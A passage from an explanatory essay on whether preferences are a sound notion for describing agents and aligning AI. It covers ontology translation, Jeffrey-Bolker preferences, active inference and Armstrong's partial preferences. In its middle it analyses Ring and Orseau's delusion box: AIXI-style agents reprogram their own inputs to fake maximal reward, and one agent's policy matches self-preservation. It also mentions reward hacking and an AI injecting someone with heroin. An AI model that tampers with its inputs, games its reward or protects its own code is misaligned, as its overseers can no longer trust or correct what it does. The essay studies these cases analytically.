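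He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map that a simple search found in ten runs gives these results, with a second goal added for comparison:

| Cell in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
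|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching cell in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the agent wanted old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the agent wanted old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Intuitively, an agent with the original goal should still go to the right-hand end. For the second goal, the new middle cell gets half the value because it matches the wanted cell about half as well.

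The ice cube example shows how the method can go wrong. Suppose an agent's old model has two states, a cold room that always gives a cold reading and a warm room that always gives a warm one. Heating makes a cold room warm, and otherwise the state never changes. The agent wants the room to be warm. It then discovers a third state, a warm room with permanent ice on the sensor, which always gives a cold reading. If φ matched this state to "warm", the old model would predict a warm reading with certainty and always be wrong. De Blanc's measure of error gives this an infinite penalty. In this small case, the map with the lowest total error matches the iced room entirely to "cold", although the room is warm.

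The translated utility is therefore 1 for a warm room with a clear sensor and 0 for a warm room with ice on the sensor, so an agent that wanted warm air now wants a warm reading. De Blanc hoped to avoid such goals because he thought designers care about the world, not the signals an agent receives from it. He calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models, and offers it as a starting point. The example suggests that a better method would need to recognise that the old model was wrong about the sensor, not the room.

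### Preferences over events

Translation is necessary only if the utility function must apply to complete descriptions of the world. Demski (2020) argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that it need not. He rejects a view he calls "reductive utility", in which a world is a complete physical configuration and a utility function gives each world a number that a computer could calculate from that configuration. On this view, if someone cares about beauty and the world consists of quarks, the function has to contain a procedure for detecting beauty in quarks.

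Demski sketches an alternative using a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which preferences apply to events. His own position rests more on logical induction, which lets an agent revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit through bets. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, an event is anything that might be true, such as "the room is warm tonight". Events can combine through "and", "or" and "not", but there need not be any complete worlds beneath them. It may always be possible to add more detail. The main requirement is that the value of an event be the average of the values of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. For two events A and B that can't both happen,

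U(A or B) = [P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the occupant gives a probability of 0.6 to a warm room with the window shut, which has value 10, and 0.2 to a warm room with the window open, which has value 6. A warm room then has value (0.6 · 10 + 0.2 · 6) / 0.8 = 9. The occupant could divide each case further by whether the neighbours are noisy, but never has to describe individual particles. The occupant can still prefer a warm room after quantum physics is discovered, because that preference was never about atoms.

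The framework also allows preferences that no computer could evaluate from a complete description of the world. Demski's example is a button that is worth 10 if someone ever presses it and −10 if nobody ever does. A program that searches an endless history for a press will never finish if there isn't one. But an agent that thinks a press has probability 0.9 can value its situation at 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 10 = 8, and revise this figure as the days pass.

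This removes the need to define a person's utility in terms of physics before saying that the person has preferences. It doesn't remove the pointers problem, because an AI that wants to make the room warm still has to know which physical arrangements make "the room is warm" true, and the occupant still values the event "the ghost is comfortable". A critical review published with Demski's essay accepts that the problem of ontology is real but finds only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to explain what language the events belong to and how an agent revises its values as it learns. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs preferences that computers can't evaluate.

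Demski starts from the idea that beliefs concern what an agent can think about. On this view, the thermostat can have beliefs about very few events, because it can distinguish a low reading from a high one but not cold air from an ice cube. If a system can have preferences only about events it can distinguish, the thermostat's preference is about the reading. Teleological theories give a different answer because they also take account of why someone made the thermostat.

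### An agent that controls its own inputs

An agent that prefers certain readings has a reason to interfere with the sensor. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between the agent and the rest of its environment, and everything the agent observes passes through it. At first the box changes nothing, but the agent can reprogram it to turn any observation into any other.

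They consider four idealised agents based on AIXI. A reinforcement learner, which wants reward, sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), even if the agent would otherwise get a perfect reward whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

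P > 1 / (2 − r).

If a learning heater controller receives a reward of 0.8 per step by keeping its sensor near 20 degrees, it will switch to the box once it assigns a probability of more than about 83 per cent to the box existing. It might switch at a lower probability, since the calculation gives only an upper limit on the threshold.

Two of the other agents also use the box. One has a goal that depends only on its observations, so it makes the box produce the right observations whenever this is quicker than obtaining them from the world. Another wants to predict its observations correctly, so it makes the box output something predictable. Both stop observing the world when they do this, whereas the reinforcement learner can change its reward without altering its other observations. The fourth agent wants to learn as much as possible about its environment. It won't use the box constantly,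 because it learns very little from observations it has written itself.

One remedy is to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. Hibbard recommends this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but notes that it requires an accurate model. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. The remedy also requires the model to have variables that stand for what the designer cares about, which brings back the pointers problem.

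Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the agent either keeps its original code or becomes a simpleton that always sets the box to show 0. The reinforcement learner gets full reward from the box as long as its code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. An observer who knew only its behaviour couldn't tell whether it wants to survive or wants reward.

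The controller's apparent preferences also depend on which side of the boundary the box is on. If the box belongs to the environment, the controller receives a reward of 1 at every step. It has always wanted a high number and has found a better way to get it. If the box belongs to the agent, the reward crossing the boundary is the one the box receives from the room. The larger agent used to earn 0.8 of this reward and now ignores it while the room goes cold. An observer would probably conclude that it wanted a warm room and has stopped caring, or that it never wanted one.

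Sutton and Barto's rule doesn't settle where the box belongs. It places the calculation of reward outside the agent on the assumption that the agent can't change it at will, but this agent can change the box however it likes. As with Jiang's value functions, moving the boundary changes how a theorist describes the behaviour but not the behaviour itself. The choice of boundary matters much less for the knowledge-seeking agent, because it mostly lets observations through unchanged and so appears to want to find out about the room on either boundary.

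## Whether preferences remain a useful notion

A finished theory of agents might not mention preferences. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and they dropped the idea when they understood the role of oxygen. But a notion can also remain useful after it has been explained. Physicists still use temperature, even after finding that the temperature of a gas depends on how energetically its molecules move. Wentworth suspected that theorists might drop preferences as chemists dropped phlogiston, while his critics tend to think the notion will remain useful, as temperature has.

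### Solving for agents directly

Wentworth suspects that a theory built on an equation for subsystems with utility functions might have no use for preferences. A program that solved the equation would not have to collect preferences first and then combine them, as Armstrong's method does.

The shortcut would remove a step from the method, but a program that outputs a utility function would still give us the system's preferences. For example, we could tell that the system prefers 20 degrees to 17 because the function assigns 20 degrees a higher number.

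Also, the shortcut probably does not avoid combining preferences. Suppose the occupant makes ten choices between each pair of temperatures. They choose 20 degrees over 17 nine times, 17 over 15 eight times, and 15 over 20 six times. Each pair has a majority choice, but the three majorities form a cycle. A program could look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices, which is 20, then 17, then 15. This ranking contradicts 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 of the 30 choices.

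This calculation has no separate step for reconciling preferences, but counting every choice equally is already a rule for combining them. Perhaps the occupant chose between 15 and 20 just after reading the electricity bill, and thinks those choices were the careful ones. If each of them counts four times as much, the ranking 20, 17, 15 has an error of 1 + 2 + 24 = 27. The ranking 15, 20, 17 has an error of 1 + 8 + 16 = 25 and fits better than any other. Whoever writes the equation has to choose these weights. Armstrong makes much the same decision openly when he lets meta-preferences adjust the weights of other preferences.

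A search for utility functions would also miss some systems that have preferences, such as a committee whose members hold vetoes. A theory that replaced preferences with utility functions would therefore cover fewer cases.

### Optimising systems

A more radical proposal does without agents as well. In 2020 Alex Flint, an alignment researcher, defined an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, despite disturbances along the way. *My research agenda in agent foundations* similarly describes optimisation as steering a system's state into a smaller region of the possible states.

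The heated room fits Flint's definition. If it starts anywhere between 5 and 30 degrees, it moves to the band between 19 and 21, and it returns there after someone opens a window. Nobody has to decide whether the agent is the thermostat, the heater or the air. If someone cuts the wires to the heater, the room stops moving toward that band and no longer fits the definition, even though measures of separation barely change. An observer still has to draw a line around the whole room to distinguish an outside disturbance from a change in the system itself.

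Drifting air fits the definition too. If every starting temperature is equally likely, the thermostat narrows a range of 25 degrees to 2, or log2(25/2) ≈ 3.6 bits. With the heater disconnected, the air might settle within half a degree of the outdoor temperature. That narrows 25 degrees to 1, or about 4.6 bits, so the air would seem to be the better optimiser.

Flint accepts that very simple systems can qualify as optimising systems and compares such systems in other ways, including how easily a tiny change inside the system gives it a new target. Turning the dial gives the heated room a new target. No small change to the drifting air would make it settle somewhere else, because its target depends on the weather. This comparison therefore distinguishes the two cases, although the bare definition does not.

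A target set is still a crude kind of preference, since it ranks the configurations inside it above those outside. It doesn't rank 18 degrees against 10 when both are outside, and it doesn't rank lotteries. It also belongs to the system as a whole. Suppose Ana turns the dial to 17 whenever she passes it, and Ben turns it to 20. From any starting point the room ends up between 17 and 20, and a theorist can predict this without asking what either of them wants. But someone who wanted to help Ana would again need a boundary, to separate her from the rest of the system.

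### Homeostasis and error correction

One participant in the 2019 exchange agreed with Wentworth and went further, suggesting that preferences are a complicated illusion produced by some more primitive operation. The participant tentatively guessed that this operation was error minimisation and homeostasis, the process that keeps quantities such as body temperature roughly constant. Such a system compares a reading with a set point and acts to reduce the difference.

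This description is complete for the thermostat. It gives the set point, the reading and the action, and is enough to predict what will happen when someone turns the dial or puts ice on the sensor. Adding that the thermostat prefers 20 degrees would not improve any prediction.

The occupant is harder to describe this way, because they have several errors to reduce and can't eliminate them all. Suppose they want the room at 20 degrees but can afford to heat it only to 16. At a temperature t, the two errors are 20 − t and t − 16. Someone who minimises the sum of their squares will choose 18. Someone who gives the first squared error three times the weight will choose 19. Both people have the same set points, so the difference between their choices comes from the weights. These weights are preferences, because they express how much cold each person would accept to save money.

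Some of the things people want may also have no set point. An occupant may want to hear a new piece of music once, or to find out how a story ends, and neither looks much like keeping a quantity constant. Error correction can be an important part of how people work without being all of it. Byrnes, in *Re SMTM negative feedback on negative feedback*, criticises a 14-part series on psychology that treats feedback loops as a kind of grand unified theory of the brain.

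### Goals as predictions

Active inference, the extension of Friston's theory to action, replaces a utility function with a probability distribution. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) writes it as a goal distribution g over observations. Observations the agent wants to receive have high probability under g, and the surprise of an observation x is −log g(x). For example, an agent whose goal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37 degrees finds being colder surprising, so it puts on a coat to stay warm.

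Dividing each exp(u(x)) by the sum of these exponentials turns a utility function u into a goal distribution g. Suppose the occupant gives 15, 17 and 20 degrees utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Doubling the utilities leaves the occupant's preferences unchanged, including those between lotteries, but changes the distribution.

| Temperature | Utility | Goal probability | Doubled utility | Goal probability |
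|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 17 degrees | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 20 degrees | 2 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.87 |

Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the distribution, because the scaling cancels it. A single set of preferences corresponds to a family of distributions, so a goal distribution contains one more number than the preferences do. That number measures how sharply the agent favours its best outcomes.

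Whether that number matters depends on how the agent uses the distribution. An agent that only minimises its expected surprise behaves exactly like one that maximises expected utility, so doubling the utilities doubles every difference between its options without changing their order. But active inference usually adds a second term that rewards the agent for what it expects to learn about the hidden state of the world. Levine's score for a policy is the expected surprise minus this expected information gain, and the agent chooses a policy with a low score.

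Suppose the occupant can give the room any distribution of temperatures Q, by tossing coins if necessary, and a perfect thermometer shows the result. The score at each step then becomes

Σ Q(x) log [Q(x) / g(x)],

which is zero when Q equals g and positive otherwise. An occupant who follows this formula will choose 20 degrees only 67 per cent of the time. Always choosing it would give a worse score of −ln 0.67 ≈ 0.4. After the utilities double, the same occupant will choose 20 degrees 87 per cent of the time. An agent that maximises expected utility would always choose 20 in both cases. If the occupant could not toss coins and the heater were perfectly reliable, the difference between the theories would disappear here, because no fixed choice of temperature would bring any information.

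The two theories are therefore only partly equivalent. Levine points out that any bounded utility over observations has a matching goal distribution. But the utility in the matching case depends only on observations and adds up over time, so it can't represent a preference for warm air over a warm reading, or for a cold morning only if a warm evening follows. The information term also has no counterpart in a utility function over temperatures.

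Ratoff argued that predictive processing, the broader theory of the brain as a predictor, undermines the usual separation in AI safety between how intelligent an agent is and what it wants. *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022) rejects this and attributes the danger to agents that can have arbitrary goals. Levine's translation supports the rejection, because if every bounded utility over observations can be written as a prediction, then writing goals as predictions doesn't exclude any of the harmful ones.

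Online critics of prediction-error theories of value have made a related complaint. One granted that such a theory can represent human values closely if someone chooses the right predictions, but objected that minimising error doesn't determine which predictions those are. Another thought the word "prediction" was misleading, because a model of the future is a prediction if someone adjusts it to fit the world, but an intention if they adjust the world to fit it. The goal distribution is an intention in this sense. An agent that replaced it with what it actually expected to happen would have no reason to warm a cold room, and might look for the most predictable place, such as a dark and quiet room.

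A person's goals can't be recovered from their honest predictions just by picking out the events they expect only because of what they plan to do, since those events can include unwanted side effects. The occupant expects a warm room this evening because they intend to turn on the heater. They expect a higher electricity bill for the same reason, though they don't want it.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, starts from similar ideas but uses them to restrict preferences to living things. He argues that only living agents use entropy to generate their own actions, through a kind of computation inseparable from its physical basis, and that desire and value essentially consist in this. His criterion would exclude the thermostat and include the occupant. On his view a simulated "agent" has no real motivation, which would explain reward hacking, where a system obtains a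 high score without doing what its designers wanted. The evidence from reward hacking is weak, though, because people also find ways to obtain a reward without what it normally accompanies, as when they sweeten coffee with saccharin, and they still desire sweetness when they do.

### Partial preferences

Armstrong takes a less drastic approach, keeping preferences but looking for them only in certain places and not expecting them to be orderly. He tells a story that he offers as inspiration, not as accurate history. In it, evolution first produced creatures that were driven by instinct and needed no preferences, such as baby turtles that walk towards the light because the sea used to be brighter than the land. Later it produced creatures that could plan, and these needed preferences, because without them every plan would seem as good as any other. Because evolution is untidy, these creatures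 kept many instincts, and their preferences were incomplete and sometimes contradictory.

The story suggests where the notion of preferences clearly applies. A thermostat, like the turtle, goes straight from a signal to an action. The occupant imagines a warm room and a cold one and compares them, and that comparison is one of Armstrong's partial preferences. Armstrong's method turns partial preferences into a ranking of all possible worlds by grouping similar ones, extending each group to cases the person has never considered, and combining the results.

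One reader of the agenda doubted that anyone could carry out the second step. The reader valued the existence of positive conscious experiences but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one. Armstrong replied that the difficulty belonged to an earlier step, which connects the symbols in a person's mental model to the world, and agreed that machine learning could not yet do this.

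Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, was sympathetic to the agenda but thought much of the difficulty was in that connection. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he argues that human values appear only in a narrow range of descriptions, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. Training an AI only to predict people accurately would push it toward more detailed descriptions, in which values don't appear. He compares Armstrong's outline to a dam blueprint drawn by someone who has not yet studied steel and water.

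A commenter objected that their own values also covered biology and statistics, since those values included a healthy body and a large, happy population. Steiner answered that he was talking about the terms people use, not the things they care about. "Healthy" doesn't specify what each organ should be doing. Today a doctor might give the same treatment to someone who wants to be healthy and to someone who wants to keep their organs in their present condition. If technology could replace organs with machines, the first person might agree to it and the second would refuse.

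The commenter also pointed out that a visitor to a foreign country can learn the values of the people who live there, even though people's brains encode the world differently. Steiner accepted this for everyday situations but thought that people who agree about those can still reach very different conclusions about unfamiliar ones. That seems right, and it weakens his criticism a little. If people don't extend their values in a single way, an AI that extends them differently has not necessarily made a mistake.

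Another reader went further, arguing that if preferences appear only when someone describes a person at a certain level, they belong to the description and not to the atoms. An AI would then have no "actual preferences" against which to check its results, and could only try to model people as they want others to model them. *New year, new research agenda post* proposes research into a principled way of modelling humans that reveals their preferences, including those about how they want to be modelled. The proposal is circular, because a researcher must already have some model of people to discover how they want to be modelled. Armstrong's method has a similar problem. It starts from one way of combining preferences and lets some of the person's meta-preferences modify it, so the result may depend on the starting point.

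### Preferences built from values and norms

Preferences might be real but derived from something more basic. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which treats human preferences as basic when describing people, learning about them, and deciding what AI systems ought to do. They think people construct preferences from their values and norms, and that these preferences leave out much of what the values mean.

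For example, suppose the occupant's choice between 17 and 20 degrees depends on whether they are paying for the heat, whether they have a guest, and whether anyone is ill, which makes eight possible situations. An observer who treats preferences as basic has to learn the occupant's choice in each one. An observer who knows that the occupant values thrift and follows a norm of putting guests first could work out most of the eight choices, and could make a reasonable guess about a new situation, such as one where a guest complains of the heat.

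A defender of preferences can reply that the outcomes were described too coarsely. Decision theory allows the occupant to rank "20 degrees with a guest" separately from "20 degrees alone". This works formally, but the ranking records the results of the occupant's reasoning, not the reasons. The ranking may also be incomplete, because some values are hard to compare, and a person torn between thrift and hospitality might have no settled preference until they decide.

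The distinction matters most when a preference seems to be a bad guide to what someone values. IEAI (2026), a research brief from an institute for AI ethics in Munich, notes that most deployed AI systems rest on the assumption that following people's preferences means following their values, while researchers distinguish kinds of preference by how well they reflect people's needs and desires. Preferences then stay in the theory as a summary of something else, much as temperature summarises the motion of molecules. This raises the question of what values are made of, which may be no easier to answer for an unlabelled physical system than the question about preferences.

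### Keeping a description because it predicts

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a standard for deciding which of these notions to keep. He holds that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, even if some items don't fit the pattern.

Suppose an observer records whether the room was warm on each of 100 evenings. A complete list takes 100 bits. If the room was warm on 95 of them, the observer can instead give the number of cold evenings, which takes about 7 bits, and then identify them, which takes about 26 bits (log2 of the 75,287,520 possible sets of five evenings). The total is about 33 bits, so the record contains a pattern despite the exceptions. If the room was warm on 50 evenings, the same method takes about 103 bits and saves no bits.

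A pattern in a room's temperature is not enough to establish a preference, since the room might be warm because it is summer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, proposed a similar standard for attributing aims. Under this standard, it is useless to claim that a mind wanted the exact order of 30 random coin flips, because stating what the mind wanted takes 30 bits, as many as listing the results. He added that there should be no better description that doesn't mention aims. For the warm room in summer, the weather is a better description.

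Wentworth's program already has a complete physical simulation, so it may not need a way to predict behavior with less computation. But to produce its list, it must still find patterns that different movements share, because its output is supposed to be shorter than its input. Dennett illustrated such patterns with a story about Martians who can predict every movement on Earth from physics alone. They could foresee each finger movement and vibration of the vocal cords as a stockbroker ordered 500 shares of General Motors. But if they didn't see the broker as wanting to buy shares, they would miss that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Bennett made much the same point about an animal's many ways of looking for food. A simulation of one of them would not by itself reveal what they have in common.

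By this standard, it is not useful to describe the thermostat as having preferences, but it is useful to describe the occupant that way until someone finds a shorter description that predicts as well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues may have found part of such a description, since values and norms can predict choices that a list of preferences does not cover.

A drawback of this standard is that it may not settle which preferences a system has. Dennett accepts that two observers may describe the same behaviour by different patterns, one simpler and the other with fewer exceptions, and that there may be no further fact about which is right. One observer might say that the occupant wants a warm room and sometimes forgets to turn on the heater. Another might say that the occupant wants warmth on most evenings and fresh air on a few. Both could predict equally well for the number of bits they use, but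 they would disagree about whether to install a timer.

### Whether safe AI needs a definition

Some participants in the 2019 exchange doubted the need for a definition. One said they could instead feel confident in an AI built from a theory of optimisation and agents, together with a way to point its efforts at a person so that it tries to help them. A defender of Armstrong's approach answered that such an AI might still pursue something nobody wanted. The doubter replied that it would then not be trying to help, so the theory or its application must have been wrong. The defender suspected that "help" already relied on a notion of what people want.

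The defender and the doubter found that they had been using "definition" differently. The defender mostly wanted a theory of preferences good enough to judge whether an AI would work them out properly. The doubter had been arguing against a stronger requirement, a grounded definition that someone could run as a computation to produce a representation of a person's preferences. By the end they agreed that some people should work on a theory of preferences, but still disagreed about whether safety requires one. Dale and Saad similarly observe in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that the expression "human preferences" is so flexible that some of the field's agreement about it is merely verbal.

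Armstrong later gave another argument for the need. A powerful AI can't avoid affecting the world, so its designers will want it to avoid large or dangerous effects. But physics doesn't determine which effects count as large. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial compared with slightly altering the planets' orbits over a billion years, yet people care far more about the killing. An AI must therefore know something about human values even to leave the world mostly alone.

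Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, accepted this but thought it established very little, because any highly capable AI will know a lot about human values anyway. He compared a safe AI to a well-motivated personal assistant, who can explain the consequences and ask when unsure which of two outcomes a person would prefer. Wei Dai replied with cases where asking is not enough. For instance, several people's AIs might merge into one that pursues a weighted average of those people's utility functions, and anyone who couldn't supply a utility function would lose influence. Shah hoped that AIs would find other ways to cooperate, such as giving each person points to spend on the decisions they care about most.

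Shah also gave an example of a failure caused by misunderstanding values, in which an AI injects someone with heroin because it correctly predicts that they will then want more. A theory of optimisation alone would not easily explain what is wrong with this. After the injection, the person may pursue the drug despite many obstacles, which makes them a good example of an optimising system with heroin among its targets. Ruling out the injection requires giving priority to what the person wanted beforehand, or would accept on reflection. An assistant that asks first would avoid this mistake, but its designers would still have to ensure that it didn't influence the answer.

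Designers probably need more of a theory of preferences the more they leave to the AI. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that researchers don't need to build systems with long-term goals that people would be happy to see pursued to the limit, and puts more weight on systems that reliably reject attempts to escape human control. A heating controller that can only raise or lower the temperature, and that asks when it is unsure, needs to know very little about the occupant's preferences. A system that rebuilds the house while the occupant is away for ten years needs to know much more, because it will make many decisions that the occupant never imagined, without being able to ask.
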